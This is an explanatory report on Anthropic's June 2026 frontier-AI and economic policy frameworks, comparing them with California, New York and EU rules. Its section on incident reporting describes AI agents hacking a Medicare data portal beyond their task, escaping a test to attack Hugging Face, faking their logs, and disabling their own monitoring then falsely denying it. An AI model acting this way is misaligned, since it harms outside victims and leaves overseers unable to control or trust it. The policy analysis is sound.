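# Anthropic's June 2026 policy frameworks on government oversight of AI and support for workers

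## What Anthropic published on June 10, 2026, and why then

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, published two policy proposals on June 10, 2026, both written mainly for the US government. The Advanced AI Framework concerns catastrophic risks from the most capable AI models and would give government the legal power to block or deter their release. The Economic Policy Framework concerns job loss caused by AI. Chief executive Dario Amodei made the case for both in an essay published the same day, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argued that AI now advances much faster than governments make policy and that binding rules have become necessary. Axios, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), judged that the ideas went far beyond anything then under serious consideration in Washington.

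Both frameworks are policy recommendations rather than bills. Amodei calls the first, the Advanced AI Framework, a "legislative proposal", but it sets out its recommended provisions in ordinary prose, not statutory text. On the hardest question, how a government would actually stop a dangerous model, it offers a set of options that lawmakers could combine. Anthropic (2026) says there that it is "more confident about some parts" than others, and invites feedback. The company is more tentative about the economy. The Economic Policy Framework (Anthropic, 2026) limits its recommendations to the effects of AI that exists already or will arrive within roughly a year, and it declines to endorse specific policies for the worst level of unemployment. Anthropic hopes that other countries will adapt both sets of ideas to their own institutions.

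### Some terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers train it by running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, usually measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Anthropic would set its legal threshold at 10²⁵ training FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations. A machine performing a million billion operations per second would need more than 300 years to finish them, so developers spread the work over thousands of chips. Compute appeals to lawmakers because it is easy to count, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

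Deploying a model means putting it to use, whether with the public, a few chosen partners, or only the developer's own staff (internal deployment). A safeguard is a measure that stops people from using a model's dangerous abilities to cause harm, or stops the model itself from causing harm. Classifiers, for example, are separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. According to Anthropic's launch post *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), flagged requests go to a weaker model instead. The same model can therefore be fairly safe in one deployment and dangerous in another.

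### From April to June

Most of Amodei's argument rests on Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on April 7. The company decided against a general release and instead gave access to a group of organizations through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had comparable tools. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

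Anthropic restricted the model because it was skilled at hacking. In a few weeks, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control. On June 2, when Anthropic invited about 150 more organizations to join, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

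These totals come from Anthropic and its partners, who had reasons to publicize them. The three examples are firmer evidence because the software's maintainers have patched all of them. Some outside observers also took the restriction seriously. Willison (2026), a software developer, chose the title *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) called the program a departure from how companies had released proprietary frontier models until then.

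The federal government responded on June 2, when President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Most of the order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is about defending computer systems, but one section deals with frontier models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The NSA's director would use this process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement with developers. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026) gives the deadline as August 1. Participating developers would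 let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The section ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

Trump had planned to sign the order in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute. He disliked "certain aspects" of the text and worried that it could hold back America's lead over China, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Accounts differ on how much the text changed after that. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the signed order as narrower than the shelved version, while Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found it nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on May 22. Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves drugs, but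 both the May draft and the final text banned licensing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

Eight days before Anthropic published its frameworks, federal policy on frontier models was voluntary, mostly secret and limited to cyber risk. Amodei thanked the administration for an incremental step and asked for more. Anthropic wanted mandatory testing for four kinds of risk, with public results.

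On June 4, two days after the order, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a post by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. It is about a different danger, recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system could design and build its own successor without people. They wrote that Anthropic had not reached that point, but that AI was already doing much of the work. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark concede that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. They also report that the length of the tasks AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, down from every seven, and had reached 12 hours of human work with Claude Opus 4.6. The underlying measure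 is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time.

Favaro and Clark concluded that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, and that Anthropic would expect to use that option if its rivals verifiably did the same. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported outsiders' doubts about the forecast. The post helps explain why the Advanced AI Framework lists automated research and development as a danger alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks.

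On Tuesday, June 9, one day before it published the frameworks, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported the launch on the Tuesday, and Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) covered the policy proposals on the Wednesday, although some accounts give a single date for both. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 was released to the general public with safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers with some of the safeguards lifted. Both are in what Anthropic calls the Mythos class, its tier above Opus. Nine weeks earlier, the company had thought a model of that class too dangerous for general release, but it now considered its safeguards strong enough. The US government disagreed and ordered restrictions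 on access on June 12. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes the dispute as resolved with new safeguards.

### Amodei's argument

Amodei begins by arguing that AI is advancing much faster than Congress can legislate. Four years earlier, AI models could hardly write one sensible line of code. By June 2026 they wrote most of the software at the leading AI companies, while Congress can take several years to pass a law. He illustrates the mismatch with Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello while an army cuts down his forest. Amodei expects AI to keep advancing at this pace because of scaling laws, the regular improvement in AI models as developers train them with more computing power. He predicts that if the pattern lasts another year or two, the result will be "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

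Much depends on that prediction, and it is less certain than the record behind it. Strictly speaking, scaling laws describe how a model's prediction errors shrink as compute grows. The claim that general ability will keep rising in step is an extrapolation, though it has held up well so far. Favaro and Clark acknowledged that the curve could flatten but thought it unlikely.

Amodei also explains why Anthropic had not asked for binding rules before. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, the company could see that AI might one day help make biological weapons or escape human control, but not what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A law written then could easily have missed the real dangers. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He also draws a lesson from Anthropic's own voluntary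 safety policy, which is that under a fixed list of requirements, items that matter very little can take 95% of the compliance effort while some of the largest risks are missing from the list. The company therefore backed measures that kept options open, such as transparency laws, export controls on chips and better data on AI's effects on jobs.

Mythos Preview changed the calculation. Amodei writes that it "proves beyond doubt" that AI models have become tools of national strategic importance. He adds that biological risks and risks from AI acting on its own may soon follow. The proof is good for cybersecurity, where there are real flaws and patches, but for the other dangers the essay offers a forecast. Anthropic had published some evidence on biology in its launch post the day before. It reported that Mythos-class models, without special training, had outperformed dedicated protein models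 at predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The viruses studied carry gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

Amodei therefore calls for binding regulation. He compares frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly made, and proposes a regulator modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Developers would have to submit their models to testing and auditing, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Amodei thinks AI may later resemble nuclear material more than aircraft and need stricter treatment, but he does not want to legislate for that yet.

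If legislatures are as slow as Amodei says, a law based on these proposals may arrive after the models it was meant for. Anthropic warns on its web page *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which has the same title as the essay, that AI's progress may make some of the company's economic proposals inadequate before anyone can implement them. Amodei answers that the moment is unusually favorable because the risks are now visible and the public has turned against an unregulated industry. Some parts of government do move quickly, and the June 12 order came three days after Fable 5 went on sale.

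Other circumstances also made June convenient. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* calls the timing deliberate and cites three: Anthropic was in court against the Pentagon, which had blacklisted it as a supply chain risk; it was preparing to sell shares to the public; and Congress was negotiating a law that would override state AI rules. The company had filed confidentially for the share sale just over a week before the Fable launch. These circumstances don't establish a motive, and a company that fully believed Amodei's essay would also have had reason to publish before Congress decided.

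The essay's five policy areas are regulation and public safety, macroeconomics and tax, scientific innovation, the balance of power between state and society, and geopolitics. The frameworks cover only the first two. Amodei's recommendations on the other three include faster approval of drugs discovered with AI, a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, and a coalition of democracies that shares advanced chips and denies them to adversaries. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* objects to the worldview behind the coalition, in which AI is a strategic weapon and cooperation is mainly an alliance against autocracies.

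### The two frameworks in outline

The Advanced AI Framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development that could worsen the other three. They would also have to publish the results, report on their overall risk at least every six months, protect their models against theft, and report serious incidents to an unspecified government body, which Anthropic calls the Agency. An independent evaluator with no financial interest in the developer would review the risk report and publish its own assessment. In the companion summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic argues that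 transparency is no longer enough, so the Agency would also need some means to block or deter dangerous deployments, with safeguards against abuse of that power. Anthropic also argues that Congress should not displace state law unless it passes something at least as strong. The second part of the framework recommends public investment in defences against biological and cyber attacks, wherever they come from.

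The Economic Policy Framework is a contingency plan. Anthropic does not claim to know how many jobs AI will eliminate, and says it aims to buy time for workers, firms and governments to adapt. It first asks for better statistics, a small government unit to track AI's effects, and benefit systems that can handle a sudden rise in claims. The other measures depend mainly on the unemployment rate. In Tier 1, at about 5%, government would give more Americans capital accounts, which are investment accounts funded early so that holders share in later growth, and would help displaced workers into new jobs. In Tier 2, at about 10%, it would extend unemployment insurance and might regulate how quickly firms replace people. Tier 3 begins when unemployment exceeds historical peaks. For this tier, Anthropic discusses new taxes and shared income, such as a universal basic income, without yet recommending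 any. Anthropic also committed $200 million to research on such policies and $150 million to an early-career fellowship program, though Fortune (2026) could find few details of the research money on the day of the announcement.

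## Which developers and which dangers the rules would cover

The Advanced AI Framework would apply only to "covered developers", companies that develop models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and that either earn more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The revenue threshold would rise with inflation.

### Working out the compute

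Engineers usually estimate the training compute of a language model with a short formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, which makes six. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

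6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

or nearly twice the threshold. With the same data, a model would cross the line at about 111 billion parameters.

The European Commission, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), favors training compute because this measure combines a model's size and the amount of its data in one number, but concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for ability. Many recent models, for example, use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only that fraction. A model with a trillion parameters that used 30 billion for each token would need 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on the same 15 trillion tokens. That is well below the threshold, even though the model would be five times as large as the one above.

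Anthropic does not specify which computation counts toward the total. Developers now use a good deal of computation for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it when it succeeds at practice tasks, and a bill would have to state whether to include that computation. Anthropic uses the phrase "covered model" throughout without defining it, so it is unclear whether a covered developer would also have to test its smaller models.

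### Three invented companies

Alder is a start-up with rich investors. It trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, spends $2 billion a year on AI research and earns $40 million. Alder is a covered developer because of its spending.

Birch trains a model as large as Alder's, earns $480 million from AI and spends $950 million on research. It is not a covered developer, because both dollar amounts fall below their thresholds and the test does not add them together. Birch's model could still be as dangerous as Alder's.

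Cedar earns $4 billion a year from software built on other companies' models but trains no large model itself, so it would not be a covered developer. The duties would fall on the companies whose models it uses. Under New York's law, too, companies that only use, host or build on others' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

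### Compared with California, New York and the EU

| | Training compute | Money test | Updating the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI Framework | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Over $500 million in AI revenue, or over $1 billion in AI research spending | The Agency reviews them at least yearly |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in gross revenue, for the fuller duties | A state department makes yearly recommendations to the legislature |
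| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Same as California | A state office may recommend changes in a yearly report from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | None | The European Commission can amend them |

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, sets two levels of duties. Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer" and has some duties, while a frontier developer whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has more. The copy of the law in AGORA, a database of AI laws, counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the number of operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It also adds together the revenue of affiliated companies, so a developer can't avoid the higher level by splitting itself up. Anthropic's proposal has no equivalent of either rule.

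Anthropic's test is stricter than California's in some respects and looser in others. Its compute threshold is a tenth of California's, and it would impose the full set of duties on a company like Alder that spends heavily but earns little. But if Birch trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, it would have some duties in California and none under Anthropic's proposal.

New York now has the same thresholds. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original RAISE Act considered how much a developer spent on compute. It also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Lawmakers removed both provisions in an amendment that the governor signed on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The removal of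 the distillation provision matters because distillation can pass on a large model's abilities with much less compute. Anthropic's coverage test has no distillation clause either. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York, unlike California, exempts universities doing academic research.

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* (text as of July 27, 2026). Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, but may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The presumption does not depend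 on a company's revenue or spending, so both Alder and Birch would have to notify the Commission.

### Who would probably qualify in late 2026

Developers often keep their training compute secret, so outsiders must estimate it. By mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI models, had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. Where a developer gave too little information, Epoch often inferred the compute from test scores. When it checked this method on models whose training compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

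OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all have models on the list. All five are far above at least one of the financial thresholds and have trained larger models since, so they would almost certainly be covered developers. Nvidia, best known for chips, probably would be too. It trained Nemotron-4 340B with about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The French company Mistral has two models above the compute threshold but is much smaller, so whether it is covered would depend on its finances. Epoch puts Metabrain, a model from the oil company Saudi Aramco, at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Aramco's gross revenue is very large, but Anthropic would count only revenue derived from AI, a term it does not define.

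Some of these developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One example is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic proposes no exemption for these developers. The EU exempts open-source developers from some duties unless their model poses systemic risk, according to the current text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

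Chinese developers could qualify as well, since nationality is not part of the test. Epoch's list includes ByteDance's Doubao-pro, Huawei's Pangu Ultra and Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, and ByteDance and Huawei are surely rich enough to meet the spending condition. DeepSeek is harder to place because Epoch puts its older DeepSeek-v2 at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. But according to Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter (*AI #173*), the company had raised $7.5 billion by June 2026, so it could afford to pass both tests.

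A US law could enforce the rules against these companies by making compliance a condition of doing business in the country. New York and the EU have set precedents. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as published by Public.Law, bars large frontier developers from deploying a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement. The EU requires foreign developers to appoint a representative in the Union before they offer a general-purpose model there. It exempts some open-source models, but not those that pose systemic risk.

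Such conditions work on a company that sells a service to Americans or has American assets to lose, but they do little about one that posts its model's weights online from China. An American firm could download the model and offer it to customers. If the firm only hosts the model, it is not a developer under New York's law or, on a plain reading, under Anthropic's proposal. In June, Mowshowitz relayed a report that Microsoft was considering DeepSeek for its Copilot assistant. Congress would have to put some duties on hosts to close this gap, and Anthropic does not suggest any.

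### Whether the thresholds would last

Mowshowitz reads the financial conditions as the main filter and the compute condition as a secondary check, in case a company does not train models. He worries that people will see the 10²⁵ compute figure and "lose their minds" without noticing that it is an additional requirement, and he would either raise it to 10²⁶ or drop it.

Dropping the compute threshold would bring in Cedar, which has no models to test. Raising it is easier to defend, since that would match California and New York. On Epoch AI's mid-2025 estimates, the higher threshold would have left out Meta, whose largest model stood at 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the choice between the two thresholds matters less as models grow. Epoch projected around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Anthropic could probably accept the higher threshold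 without losing much coverage, except where a wealthy developer trains unusually efficiently.

Efficiency is also the more serious problem, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP today and the requirement halves every year. After three years it would take 10²⁵, and the compute condition would no longer cover a model that barely had the ability. The money conditions might fail sooner, since companies like Birch could afford the training run well before then. In SB 53, California's legislature found that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

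Anthropic suggests that "it may make sense to introduce a threshold based on capabilities". This would target the danger directly but be harder to administer, because a company can calculate compute before training begins but has to build and test a model to learn what it can do. When California reviews its definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law applies to them and whether outsiders can check. A capability threshold would make both difficult. The EU avoids some of this difficulty by using compute to create a presumption that a model is covered and letting officials add capable models that fall below the compute threshold. Anthropic doesn't say whether the financial conditions would still apply under a capability threshold. If they did, a small company with a dangerous model would still be exempt.

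Anthropic also wants the Agency to review the criteria at least once a year, with input from industry, academia, government and civil society. Mowshowitz expects that by default the thresholds will either stay as they are or change haphazardly. The proposal gives little reason to expect otherwise, because it does not specify whether the Agency could change the thresholds itself or only advise Congress. The European Commission can already amend its thresholds as algorithms and hardware improve, and a US agency would need a similar power to keep up.

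### The four dangers

Anthropic limits the rules to four risks. It chose them because the harm from each would be severe and hard to reverse, and because frontier AI could plausibly cause it in the near term.

The list includes biological weapons because the AI abilities that speed up drug discovery could also make it cheaper and easier to develop a dangerous virus. It includes offensive cyber operations because software flaws like those Mythos Preview found could expose hospitals and power grids to attack. Loss of control means an AI system acts outside its developer's control.

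Automated research and development differs from the other three risks because it is listed only for its effect on them. The framework refers to automated research "in key domains", which could include biology, while Anthropic's companion summary describes only the automation of AI research. The framework's broader wording would require developers to test for more.

The proposed rules would not cover several familiar worries about AI, including discrimination, child safety and the concentration of political power. Anthropic would leave child safety and consumer protection to the states. The proposal also omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which the rules in California and New York include.

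### What counts as catastrophic

Anthropic defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's activities with a covered model will contribute materially to "significant death, injury, or damage". It does not put a number on "significant". SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), both set the threshold at the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

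Yet a footnote in the framework recommends a definition "in line with" SB 53. A lawmaker could take this to mean adopting California's numbers, or only its general approach.

If criminals used a model to attack 500 hospitals one at a time and did $4 million of damage to each, the total would be $2 billion. None of the attacks would come near California's threshold if each counted as a separate incident, but the combined damage might well count as "significant" in Anthropic's wording.

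California's definition also covers cyberattacks only when the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". It could therefore exclude attacks by criminals who direct the model closely, although Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of the danger from skilled attackers with a powerful tool. A bill that copied SB 53 word for word would weaken the framework's cyber category. Leaving "significant" undefined is not much better, because developers could not know in advance what it covered and courts would have to decide. Congress could keep California's numbers, count linked attacks together and drop the supervision condition.

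Mowshowitz considers the four risks a good choice if there have to be four, but he would add a catch-all term because nobody knows what the future will bring. Anthropic partly agrees, saying the list "may need to be adjusted over time". However, it proposes an annual review of the criteria for covered developers and sets no schedule for revising the risks.

The case against a catch-all is that it would give officials a vague power over products they dislike. Amodei's essay would allow the government to block models only for the four named risks, partly to guard against political favoritism. That is a good reason to keep a catch-all out of the blocking power but a weak one for leaving it out of the reporting rules, because Congress could require developers to disclose any other catastrophic risk they find without letting the Agency block a model over it.

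## What developers would have to disclose and protect

### The safety framework

Anthropic would first require a covered developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The developer would have to list the models the framework applies to and explain how it evaluates each of the four risks, including the standards, tests and safeguards it uses. It would also have to name the corporate officer primarily accountable for carrying out the framework and describe how it can change the framework.

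*California SB 53* (2025) already requires large developers to publish a similar framework, with more detail than Anthropic proposes on some points, such as how the company will respond to incidents. A developer that materially changes its framework must also publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. Anthropic's proposal adds the named officer and the evaluation of automated research and development, which the California law does not list as a risk.

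Once a year, the developer would certify to the Agency that it had complied with its framework, and it would face civil penalties for material misrepresentation. California has no such certificate. Two disputes there suggest that one might help, because a company that had to certify compliance would have to answer accusations of noncompliance formally. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI said it believed it was in compliance, and the Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. In September another complaint, from the Midas Project, claimed that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

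Certification is only as demanding as the developer's framework, though, so a developer that promises little can honestly sign. The proposal also lists penalties for failing to run evaluations, publish a framework or report incidents, but none for breaking the framework itself, which California does penalize. Under Anthropic's text, a developer might pay no penalty for openly departing from its own rules, though it would be liable for lying about it.

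### System cards and risk reports

The developer would also have to publish a system card when it opens a model to general access, if the model is materially more capable in any of the four risk categories than any the developer has deployed before. The same duty would apply if the model's safeguards are materially weaker than those on an earlier model of comparable or greater ability, for example because the company relaxed its biology classifiers. The card would summarize the tests and their results, the model's abilities, limits and observed behavior, and any change to the developer's earlier assessment of risk.

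Under these triggers, developers would not have to write a card for a minor model that adds no danger. California requires a report for every new or substantially modified frontier model, including one released only to selected customers. Under Anthropic's wording, Claude Mythos Preview would not have needed a system card, because the company never made it generally available. That is odd, given how much Amodei relies on that model to make his case. It may be a drafting error, since the framework's introduction to these provisions calls for a card "whenever" a developer releases a covered model.

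A risk report, due at least every six months, would fill some of this gap. It would cover every model the developer serves to outsiders and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. For each of the four risks, the developer would explain how harm might occur, what its models can do, which safeguards it uses and how much risk remains. Anthropic's companion summary presents this as a step beyond California and New York law. California receives summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, but keeps them confidential. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made the internal assessments public, according to a California Legislature bill analysis.

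Anthropic also proposes a test of how much the public version must reveal. A reader should be able to follow most of the reasoning from public information alone and reach "a similar overall conclusion about the level of risk" as someone who has all the developer's information. For example, a developer that rates its biological risk as low could withhold the exact questions it used to test the model, since a reader who saw them would still judge the risk low, but it would have to disclose that its testers had got past the safeguards in an afternoon. Members of the public cannot apply this test because they don't know what is missing, but the independent evaluator could, since it would see the unredacted report and comment on the redactions.

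A report can pass the test and still be wrong. Anthropic already publishes risk reports under its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In the first, in February, it rated a risk from its models as very low, but in August it changed that rating to low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the company had not considered the platforms on which contractors give feedback on its models as a source of risk. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the missing bioweapon filters raised real-world risk, but says the discovery makes similar unknown problems more likely. In February, an insider with full access would probably have accepted the same rating as the public did.

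The correction is still a good argument for requiring developers to report periodically. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he was skeptical of periodic reports at first but changed his mind because the August report contained a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose. That report was also 186 pages long, so few members of the public will ever apply the test.

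In all these public documents, developers could redact trade secrets, anything whose release would materially compromise public safety, model security or national security, and anything other laws require them to withhold. They could redact only as much as necessary and would have to note the nature of each redaction. California's rule is similar, but it also requires developers to justify their redactions and keep the full text for five years. A federal bill should also require developers to keep the full text, because an investigator may need it long after the evaluator is no longer involved.

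### Which incidents developers would have to report

Developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the Agency within 15 days. That period would start when a developer discovers the incident or facts that would give it a reasonable belief that one has occurred, so a company could not delay the deadline by leaving its investigation unfinished. California also allows 15 days, while New York allows 72 hours. California shortens the deadline to 24 hours when people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and Anthropic proposes no comparable rule.

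An event would count as a critical safety incident if it fell into one of four categories:

1. Someone takes a covered model's weights without authorization, or deliberately and maliciously alters them.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Behavior in a test designed to provoke such deception is excluded.

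Most of this is California's wording, but the first category is an improvement. California requires developers to report the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. Thieves could hold a stolen model for months before hurting anyone, and by then a report would be of little use. Anthropic would have developers report the theft itself.

The definition fits less well with an incident that began on June 19, nine days after Anthropic published it. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from one Australian health body, the agent hacked into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach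 by August 12, after reviewing billions of past runs. On September 10, the company emailed a public tip inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff noticed the message about a day and a half later. The prime minister complained about OpenAI's delay, according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (2026).

Anthropic's text would probably not have required a report. Nobody stole or altered a model's weights. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, so it is hard to argue that the incident involved the "significant death, injury, or damage" of a catastrophic risk. The agent was arguably out of control, but nobody was hurt. The fourth category covers deception of the developer, but the agent broke through the defenses of an Australian agency.

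If the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it by August 27, two weeks before it wrote to Australia. But the report would have gone to the American Agency, which would share it with federal agencies and national laboratories. Anthropic does not propose any duty to tell the victim.

The same problem arose when OpenAI agents escaped from an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The legal research group LawAI examined whether the laws of California, New York and Illinois required a report and found the answer "far from clear". The fourth category is more likely to apply here, because Mission Local, citing an outside investigation, reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception to defeat monitoring. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking, so the exclusion for tests that provoke deception might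 not cover this case. For the category to apply, the company would still have had to conclude that the episode demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

That last condition also determines whether Anthropic's definition covers the cases OpenAI reported on October 20. Agents doing routine work had weakened the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. The definition would not apply where an agent weakened monitoring without deceiving anyone. The false denial comes closer, although a lawyer could argue that the agent lied about weakening the monitoring but did not use the lie to weaken it. A cautious developer would still report such a case, but a reluctant one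 could defend not reporting it.

The public knows about the October cases because OpenAI chose to disclose them. In September it had begun publishing reports of misaligned behavior, starting with six, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). The June proposal would therefore require less disclosure than OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, was making voluntarily three months later. OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how to implement the California law, likewise says the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

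Congress could add a category for any model that breaks into an outside system without permission, and another for any model that disables its developer's monitoring, whether or not it deceives anyone. The Agency would then receive many reports of minor failures. That seems worthwhile, since the reports would be confidential and minor failures are the least harmful warning a regulator can get. To keep the burden down, a bill could let developers report the least serious cases in batches.

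### Protecting the models

California requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased model weights. Anthropic's proposal would require them to run a security program covering the weights, the computers that train and run the models, trusted partners' access and the company's internal development work. The program would have to protect against threats from outsiders and insiders. Developers would describe it in general terms in the safety framework and give the Agency detailed documentation on request.

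The framework doesn't specify how strong the program must be. It says the program should be "scaled to the consequences of compromise", which sounds sensible but would be hard to enforce until the Agency defined it. The strictest measures may also be impractical for now. In its published goals, Anthropic says it has become skeptical that isolated networks are feasible within the next one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive.

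Developers would have to regularly test their defenses by attacking them, a practice called penetration testing. The tests would cover model weights, training infrastructure, insider threats, and algorithmic secrets (the methods that make a company's training work). Developers would tell the Agency which categories of weakness they had found and how much progress they had made in fixing them.

Distillation needs different defenses because the copier needs only a model's answers, not its weights. An attacker can collect these answers through one ordinary customer account or thousands of them. Anthropic wants developers to have channels for reporting such attempts, and their own countermeasures, to the Agency and to each other. Sharing matters because a copier blocked by one company can move on to another. The detailed provision creates the channels but does not clearly oblige anyone to use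 them. Distillation also would not count as a critical safety incident, since nobody takes the weights.

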